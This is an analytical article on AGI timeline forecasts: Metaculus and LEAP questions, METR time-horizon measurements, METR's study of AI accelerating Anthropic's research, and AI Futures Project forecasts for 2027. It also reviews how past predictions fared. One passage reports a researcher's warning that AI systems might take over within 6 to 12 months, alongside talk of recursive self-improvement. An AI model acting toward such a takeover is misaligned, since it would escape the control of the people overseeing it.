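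A very capable system can also fail to meet the conditions for odd reasons. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of the old video game Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single system. An AI company has little commercial reason to show that its best model can explore all the game's rooms, or to train it to pass as human for two hours. If no company does so, the question could stay open long after AI has transformed office work.

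Metaculus also accepts a credible statement from the developers that a system meets the weaker question's conditions. If people dispute the statement, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The date therefore depends partly on what a company chooses to announce and, in a dispute, on how three people read the rules.

### Why the dates are decades apart

The Metaculus date for general AI is about 25 years earlier than the 2057 date implied by LEAP's experts. Much of the gap must come from their different definitions of general AI. A system could assemble the model car and pass the tests that Metaculus requires, yet still be a worse accountant than a good human one, and Metaculus sets no limit on what the system costs to run. Under LEAP's definition, the system must be able to do the accountant's job and every other office job. Metaculus is stricter in one respect, because it requires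 physical skill and LEAP does not.

LEAP's date is also about 15 years later than the 2042 date for HLMI, which is surprising because HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human workers. LEAP requires AI to beat professionals near the top of their field, which would make its date later. It also asks about "every" occupation, and in the AI Impacts surveys, asking about occupations instead of tasks shifted the forecast by more than half a century. The mix of experts on the panel is a less likely explanation, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

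Forecasters also differ in how much they rely on base rates, meaning how often or how fast similar things have happened before. Gizmodo quotes one LEAP expert who wrote, "Radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years." Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates. They expect slightly less progress than the experts on most LEAP questions, but their AGI date is three years earlier. AGI has never existed, so it has no obvious base rate. A forecaster who looks at recent progress in AI will get a very different answer from one who looks at how long electricity took to change factories.

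Metaculus doesn't draw its forecasters from a defined group that it is trying to represent. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, describes the platform as optimistic about AI's abilities and popular with effective altruists and readers of the forum LessWrong, many of whom expect AGI soon. Early in 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1.7% chance that general AI would not arrive by the end of 2199. LEAP's median panelist gave a 20% chance that a majority would not agree by 2100 that AGI existed. The different standards explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

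### Rewards for being right in 2050

A scoring rule encourages honesty only if the reward matters to the forecaster. At 5% interest, a promise of $100 in 2050 is worth about $31 today. LEAP's organisers have planned for at least three years of surveys, so it isn't clear that there will be a panel to hold the vote or anyone to pay the prizes. Metaculus keeps its question on general AI open until December 2199.

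Reputation doesn't reward truthful long-run forecasts very well. A forecaster who says 2028 may look foolish soon, while one who says 2050 is safe for over twenty years. Cautious people therefore have a reason to choose late dates, and people who want attention have a reason to choose early ones. The Forecasting Research Institute is developing ways to reward truthful long-run forecasts, according to its *About FRI*.

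Murphy and colleagues plan to identify the panelists who are most accurate on questions that settle soon, then examine their long-run forecasts. This sensible plan assumes that short-range skill carries over to long-range questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The horizon of a forecast for 2047 is about 25 times as long as 300 days.

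The short-range results so far suggest that the panel's AGI dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Forecasters who underestimated those 18 months could still be right that automating every office job will take decades.

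## Forecasts built on measured AI progress

Surveys and panels collect opinions, but forecasters can also estimate a date by measuring how fast AI systems' abilities are improving and extending the trend to some threshold. Kurzweil extended a trend in computing power, which is only an input to AI. Since 2025 many forecasters have preferred a measure of what AI systems can do, published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how well AI systems can work on their own.

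### Measuring AI in human hours

METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the system completes at a stated success rate. To estimate it, METR uses tasks of very different lengths. The shortest are 66 single steps from a software developer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Others are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Skilled people do the tasks so that METR knows how long each takes. Each AI system attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

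METR then fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs for a task, the AI's chance of completing it is roughly

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A computer picks the values of h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Time horizons are always measured by how long tasks take a human. An AI with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or fail at it.

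METR's first paper on the method, in March 2025, covered 13 models. GPT-2, from 2019, completed no task that takes people more than a minute, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months over those six years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists later horizons of about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

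Those results are above the old trend line. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that the time horizon for models released since 2024 doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

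### From 16 hours to a working year

AI has improved so fast that METR is running out of sufficiently hard tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. On its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats any figure above 16 hours as unreliable. For Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, it gave only a lower limit of 16 hours.

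If the horizon really was 16 hours in spring 2026, it would have to grow 125-fold, or double about seven times, to reach the roughly 2,000 hours that a full-time employee works in a year. At four months per doubling, which is slightly slower than the recent trend, that would take 28 months, until summer 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take 49 months, until spring 2030.

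METR did a similar calculation in 2025 for a working month of 167 hours and estimated that AI would reach it between late 2028 and early 2031. A month is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, so even at the older pace AI would now reach that length in the first half of 2028. Progress has been faster than METR's original range implied.

The working-year dates depend on several assumptions:

- The starting figure is right. The interval from 5 to 66 hours covers 3.7 doublings, which is a difference of 15 months at the fast pace and 26 at the slow one.
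- The horizon keeps doubling at the same pace up to lengths at which nobody has a test.
- Succeeding half the time is good enough.
- METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, resemble the rest of the economy's work.
- A horizon of one year is the point at which AI can replace an employee.

The last assumption is the least certain. Most jobs consist of many short tasks, so an AI with a time horizon of a week might be able to do a whole job. But an AI with a horizon of several years might still lack something the job needs. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. Instead, they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

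### Half right, on tidy tasks

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, praises the care that went into METR's tasks. But in *The latest AI scaling graph*, he argues that the measure rests on a flawed premise, because the time a person needs for a task is a strange way to measure how hard it is for a machine. Long multiplication is slow for people and trivial for a computer, while a small child can do things that most robots can't. This is a good reason not to apply the horizon to every kind of work. On METR's own tasks, however, AI succeeds less often the longer a task takes people.

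Marcus also objects to the 50% mark, and the data support him. Few employers would keep an accountant who gets half the accounts wrong, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58, which the formula converts to a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That last figure is not reliable, since a few faulty tasks would be enough to drag it down.

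Requiring higher reliability would delay the date, but would not by itself push it past 2045 if the trend continues. Raising the success rate from 50% to 99% takes about 11 more doublings if β stays the same. Adding these to the seven above puts 99% success on year-long tasks in 2032 at the fast pace and around the end of 2036 at the slow one.

A more serious problem is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. As Lee points out, tests like METR's use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to check. In an office, tasks depend on one another, goals change halfway through, and colleagues can disagree about whether a job was done well. Second Thoughts concluded in 2025 that METR's study had little to do with AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The study still seems to have little to do with AGI, but it looks like weaker evidence against those forecasts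 now that the doubling time has roughly halved.

Physical work is even further from METR's tasks. METR's *Featured Research* describes an analysis of nine other benchmarks, including ones for robotics and self-driving, which found rates of improvement generally similar to the seven-month doubling. But skills that improve at the same rate can start from very different levels. If robots had a horizon of one minute today, they would need 17 doublings to reach a working year, which would take ten years at seven months each and still happen before 2045.

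Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. He argues that a system trained mostly on text doesn't learn how the physical world works, and that researchers will need a different design. METR's tasks all take place on a computer, so success at them is only weak evidence against this view. He has also argued that small errors accumulate as a language model writes, which should make long tasks hopeless. That argument has held up poorly, since the time horizon METR measures has grown from seconds to many hours.

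### Inside Anthropic

Time horizons describe finished models. In 2026 METR also studied how much AI was already speeding up AI research at the companies that make them. Anthropic let METR's staff study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

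Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models didn't cause this speed-up. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for around 80% of the current speed-up, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this number is very uncertain too.

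Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few contributions entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that this will change soon. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

Even if the employees are right, a twelvefold gain for individuals can produce a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose that AI makes 45% of the work 12 times faster and doesn't change the rest. The whole job then takes 0.55 + 0.45/12, or 59%, of the time it used to, so the company works 1.7 times as fast. If AI did that 45% instantly, the company would still work only 1.8 times as fast, because the other 55% would take as long as before.

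There are also good reasons to doubt the employees' estimates. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent thought AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who know about earlier research in which programmers overestimated the benefit, gave the lowest answers of any group. An experiment would be better than a survey, but so many developers now refuse to work without AI that METR described the data from its latest experiment as unreliable in its February 2026 update.

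Earlier in 2026, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that help from AI probably wasn't enough to explain the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview. In its study, METR partly agrees. It thinks other causes played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, and it attributes most of the speed-up to AI only by October 2026.

METR may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR may also have underestimated it, since some growth rates seemed to be still rising during the study.

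Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map.

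Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in appearing to make fast progress. But METR doesn't accept payment for this work, and it had judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that wanted to exaggerate its speed would probably not have understated it. The more important limitation is that METR studied only one company over one year.

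### Forecasts for 2027

Five days later the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts when two kinds of AI will arrive. METR's study influenced these forecasts more than any other single source. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating" AI beats the best human experts at virtually every task and can automate all white-collar work.

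All the authors think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately and substantially slows development.

They convert METR's numbers into the speed-up from AI alone, which they put at 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, the speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) In August, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, so they kept only the simulated futures in which it happens. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those futures is February 2027, and it gets later if they also require the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May.

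Simpler methods give somewhat later dates. Extending the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, puts the threshold in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If the company has just had an unusually good year, those methods will all be wrong in the same direction. If the low end of METR's range is right, the total speed-up is 1.3. With 80% of that due to AI, AI multiplies the pace by only about 1.2. That is roughly what the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, and it would be no reason to move a forecast by years.

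The group's dates have also moved a lot. Its best-known scenario, from April 2025, had AI automating AI research in 2027. Its next model, the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the typical dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The dates moved largely because the group now expected less help from AI in the years before full automation. This change was sensible, since METR's study is evidence against the earlier assumption of more help. Still, a date that one assumption can move by several years, and then move back within twelve months, isn't much more reliable than the assumption.

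Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz reports that in a November 2026 podcast interview Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose organisation gave rise to METR, predicted very rapid progress very soon, thought that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. His warning is about losing control of AI, which could happen before machines can do every job. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

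These forecasts are incompatible with the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The difference in definitions widens the disagreement. The institute's AGI doesn't have to beat the very best experts, so the AI Futures Project is giving a harder achievement a higher chance, by a date more than ten years earlier. The panel answered before METR's study, and its question depends on a vote, but those differences can't explain much of the gap.

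### Whether the feedback keeps going

AI could make a company work twice as fast without leading to an intelligence explosion, if each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last.

Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, and that doubling their ability doubles the amount of research they get done each month. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2, or nine months, and the third takes just under seven. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so any number of them would fit within 48 months. Ability would grow explosively within four years, until it reached some physical limit.

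If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, because the easy discoveries have already been made, the second doubling takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and the explosion never happens. The feedback sustains itself if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before, and fades if it needs more.

A limited supply of chips makes an explosion harder. Researchers test their ideas by training models, so if a company doubled its number of AI researchers without adding computers, many of them would be left waiting for results. If doubling AI's ability raises useful research by a factor of only 1.4, the optimistic case above is no longer explosive, because each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Each doubling would therefore take about 7% longer than the last.

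Nobody knows either number well. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Early progress would speed up in both the explosive and the fading case, so a speed-up of 1.7 doesn't show which one is happening. A better test will be whether the speed-up keeps growing once AI does most of the research and spending on computers is rising more slowly.

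### What happens after about 2030

Spending will have to stop rising so fast fairly soon. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and expected it to pass a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, a single training run would cost 1% of US economic output in about 2033 and as much as the world's entire economic output in about 2040. Companies also need computers for experiments and for serving customers, as well as power stations and chip factories that take years to build. Many forecasters therefore expect growth in compute to slow around 2030.

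One source of recent gains, the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, could run out earlier. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to this method, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that work. Developers first devoted a small share of their compute to it, then raised that share quickly. If the share starts at 1% and grows tenfold a year, it reaches 100% in two years. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* discusses a possible return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026.

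Slower growth in compute wouldn't stop progress. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the year's improvements had come largely without larger training runs. METR's finding that compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration also supports this. But compute kept growing throughout, though no faster than before, and some of the new methods might not have worked without that growth.

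If the argument about compute is right, the chance of a breakthrough in any one year is highest in the next few years and then falls, which has a large effect on the odds for 2045. Suppose AI that can do all white-collar work has an 8% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived already. The total chance after n years is 1 − 0.92ⁿ, which is 79% by the end of 2045. If the yearly chance drops to 2% after 2030, the total is only 47%. The 8% and 2% are illustrative, and the table shows the totals under other assumptions.

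| Yearly chance from 2027 | Total by end of 2030 | Total by end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% throughout | 28% | 79% |
| 8% until 2030, then 2% | 28% | 47% |
| 15% until 2030, then 2% | 48% | 61% |
| 8% until 2030, then 2%, but with the fast period at half speed and so lasting until 2034 | 15% | 43% |
| No progress until 2036, then 8% for four years, then 2% | 0% | 37% |

If 2030 passes without a breakthrough, someone who holds the second view should see only a 26% chance of one in the following 15 years, against 71% for someone who expects the yearly chance to stay at 8%. A person can therefore consistently worry a lot about 2028 and think that AI in 2045 may still fall short of people at some office work.

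The last two rows show an agreed slowdown. This has become a real possibility since September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. In the table, working at half speed cuts the chance by 2030 almost in half but lowers the chance by 2045 by only four percentage points, because the same research happens a few years later. A complete halt until 2036 lowers the chance by 2045 by ten points. The effect would be smaller if chips kept getting cheaper during the halt, because developers could then catch up quickly. A slowdown would have to last for most of the next two decades to rule out 2045.

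## How earlier dated predictions turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2042 or 2045, but people have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, and enough of those dates have passed to show how such forecasts tend to go wrong.

### Any work a man can do, by 1985

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His prediction is close to the surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), except that Simon didn't require the machines to be cheaper than people. By 1985 computers could play good chess and process a payroll, but they couldn't hold a conversation or clear a dinner table.

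Other well-known predictions from the field's first decades fared as follows.

| Who and when | Prediction | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | After five minutes of questions, an average judge has at most a 70% chance of telling machine from person | About 2000 | About 25 years late |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Did not happen |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | More likely than not, a machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual work | 2000 | Did not happen |
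| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI substantially solved within a generation | 1990s | Did not happen |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Enough computing power for a humanlike mind in a $10 million supercomputer, later in a $1,000 computer | 2010 and 2030 | First part came true for the hardware only; second part open |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than human; he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | 2005–2030 | Open |

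The most quoted prediction is not in the table. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky later disputed the quotation's accuracy and context, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*. His 1967 prediction is better evidence because he made it in his own book.

These failures aren't equally bad. Good claimed only that his machine was more likely than not to be built, and someone who says that about many events should expect to be wrong about a fair number of them. Simon didn't qualify his prediction in this way. A language model did eventually pass Turing's test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

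Moravec got the hardware right. Supercomputers with the power and price he specified were on sale several years before 2010, but nobody knew how to make one think like a person. His forecast has the same weakness as Kurzweil's derivation of 2045. The forecast by Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, could still come true by 2030, largely because he gave a 25-year range instead of a single date.

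The people who made the early predictions were about as well qualified as anyone could be. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, thought that in one summer ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argue in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that this would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. Some of the organisers had built working computers, and their plan broke the problem into sensible parts. But the organisers seem to have assumed that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. Computers already did difficult calculations, so there was little reason to suspect that understanding English would be much harder.

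The best critic of the time was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, who compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. The leading researchers were far too optimistic about the next twenty years, and Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism would fade and that decent chess programs were a long way off. He gave good reasons, such as how much the meaning of a sentence depends on its context. He also suggested that digital computers might be close to the limit of what they could do, which was far too pessimistic given the progress of the next sixty years.

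### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

Famous predictions are a poor sample because people remember the embarrassing ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a larger collection of 257 AI predictions, which two researchers had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the 50% year if it gave one.

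The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but many predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as coming from experts (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions look just like everybody else's, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated that conclusion two years later.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert. The comparison used a column that recorded how the person had justified the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight options. AI researchers who offered a gut feeling therefore went into a different group from those who offered a model. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good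 each appear in both groups, and the journalist who wrote the *Life* article counted as an expert. Sotala agreed that this error must have occurred.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by type of forecaster. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, 47% of futurists and 13% of everyone else. He warned that the data were very sparse.

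AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions, after the group removed duplicates and survey summaries from the original collection and added some missing predictions. Among predictions made since 2000, the typical date was 2051 for AI researchers and 2033 for AGI researchers, though these groups included only 16 and 13 people.

The finding about clustering still holds, but more weakly. Across all groups, 36% of the predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, which gives some support to the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The surveys of AI researchers don't fit the joke, because the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 one.

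There is little evidence for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala found that only 12 of 55 predictions put AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death. In AI Impacts' version of the data, predictors' ages have almost no correlation with how far away they expected AI to be.

People who volunteer a date in public tend to give an earlier one than similar people who answer a survey. AI Impacts puts the difference at roughly a decade, and it seems to have existed from the start. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that all six public predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the dataset's median of 30 years. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of that would be 1 in 64. Yet the median answer in Michie's 1972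 poll was 50 years, so the field as a whole was less optimistic than Simon and Minsky.

### What a missed date can prove

Every predicted date for human-level AI that has passed so far was wrong. These failures don't rule out human-level AI, because the record would look the same the day before someone built it. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That still hadn't happened in 1996, almost forty years later, but the next year IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

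The number of failed predictions also matters less than how long AI has gone without arriving. If fifteen people predicted AI by 1990, their failures are no more evidence than one person's would be, since they were all wrong for the same reason, that AI hadn't arrived by then.

One crude way to weigh the wait is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened from how many opportunities it has had. After T years without success, the chance of success within the next n years is

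n / (T + n + 1)

Counting from the Dartmouth conference, researchers have tried to build human-level AI for 70 years without success. Given that record, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success in the 19 years to the end of 2045 at 19/90, or 21%, which makes it less likely than not but far from impossible. The rule uses no other information about AI, and it can mislead. In 1965 it would have given Simon's twenty-year forecast, which failed, a 67% chance.

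Armstrong and Sotala noticed that the 15 failed predictions looked much like all the others, with the same cluster around twenty years, and suspected that current predictions have the same flaws. AI Impacts points out a selection effect in this argument, since shorter-range predictions are overrepresented among those that have already failed. For example, suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people say AI is ten years away, ten say twenty and ten say thirty. If there is still no AI by the end of 2010, all the 1980 predictions have failed, along with the ten- and twenty-year predictions from 1990 and the ten-year ones from 2000. The failures include 30 ten-year predictions, 20 twenty-year ones and 10 thirty-year ones, although people made all three equally often.

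Failed predictions are therefore bound to put AI fewer years ahead than predictions in general. If the two look alike, as Armstrong and Sotala found, then recent predictions must differ from the old ones. A direct comparison is a better test, and it shows that people writing before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead. Forecasters who keep giving the same number of years despite decades of new information may not be making much use of it.

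Armstrong and Sotala's strongest argument draws on psychological research into expertise, which has found that experts judge well when a task repeats often and they quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get that feedback the next day, but nobody predicting when human-level AI will arrive has ever had it. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take and bad at predicting new ideas, and forecasters who extend a trend in computing often don't show that hard work will be enough without new ideas.

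The early forecasters were overconfident. Brilliant people with relevant experience named a decade and were wrong by at least forty years. That is a good reason to distrust a narrow range of dates from anyone, including sceptics, but not a reason to move the middle of the range later.

### Two grades for Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made an unusually large number of dated predictions, so other people can check his accuracy. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

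In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning they were only a few years off. Together these made up 86% of the total. He rated another 17 partially correct and three wrong.

Stuart Armstrong reported a more independent test in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. He told them to accept anything that had come true by 2011. One volunteer judged all 172. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site, gave harsher ratings but didn't get the statements in random order. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*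 gives the breakdown.

| Who judged | Year described | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% (and 12% "partially correct") |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's score rises from 42% to 86% mostly because he interprets his own predictions generously. He counts his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as true because people carry phones in their pockets and clip iPods to their sleeves. He also counts his prediction that computer displays would project images onto the eye, because a few such displays existed. He defends his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by citing their use in image sensors and an analysts' forecast that one type would make up 6% of the semiconductor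 market by 2015.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that this defence makes predictions true by reading them so loosely that they are no longer worth much. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. If that only meant that small devices would take over some of their functions, much of the audience already had such devices in their pockets.

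The scores also depend on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil earlier counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them correct or nearly so. He wrote that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel and, in the next sentence, that local roads were still mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counts these as two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for saying that local roads wouldn't change. Splitting can also lower his score. For 2019, the volunteers all agreed on only five statements, which they marked false. All five were about lifelike virtual contact between people, so this is arguably one mistake counted five times.

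Nobody knows what a good score would be, because the volunteers didn't mark another futurist's predictions for comparison. The 2019 prediction they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist, which many people could have guessed. Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive because other predictions were specific and far from obvious in 1999. They also think it supports Kurzweil's general model of steady exponential progress in computing. They are much less impressed by his marking of his own predictions. He found three mistakes where independent readers found dozens, so he isn't learning much from them.

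The two sets of volunteer scores are more worrying for the 2045 date, because his ten-year predictions did nearly twice as well as his twenty-year ones, and he made the 2045 forecast forty years ahead. Different people marked different statements, so the scores don't measure how fast his accuracy declines as he predicts further ahead. But they don't support the idea that his misses are small delays that even out over time.

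Kurzweil's successes were mostly in computing. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and his date was at most a year too late. When Fortune (2017) asked him for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote that he overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software, and that several of the software uses he predicted arrived just before 2019.

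Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 should be easier to assess. He has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, so he won't be the only judge.

### Dates that turned out too late

Since about 2015, forecasters have often made the opposite mistake and predicted advances too late. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026, but language models were doing it by 2023.

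Mathematics has produced the biggest surprises. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made, discussed and revised forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that made others more accurate. Both groups thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters thought it less likely than the experts did.

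In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that their AI systems had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-level result. The olympiad's markers graded Google's answers, while former medallists graded OpenAI's. Todd found that forecasters on LEAP have since made the same kind of error.

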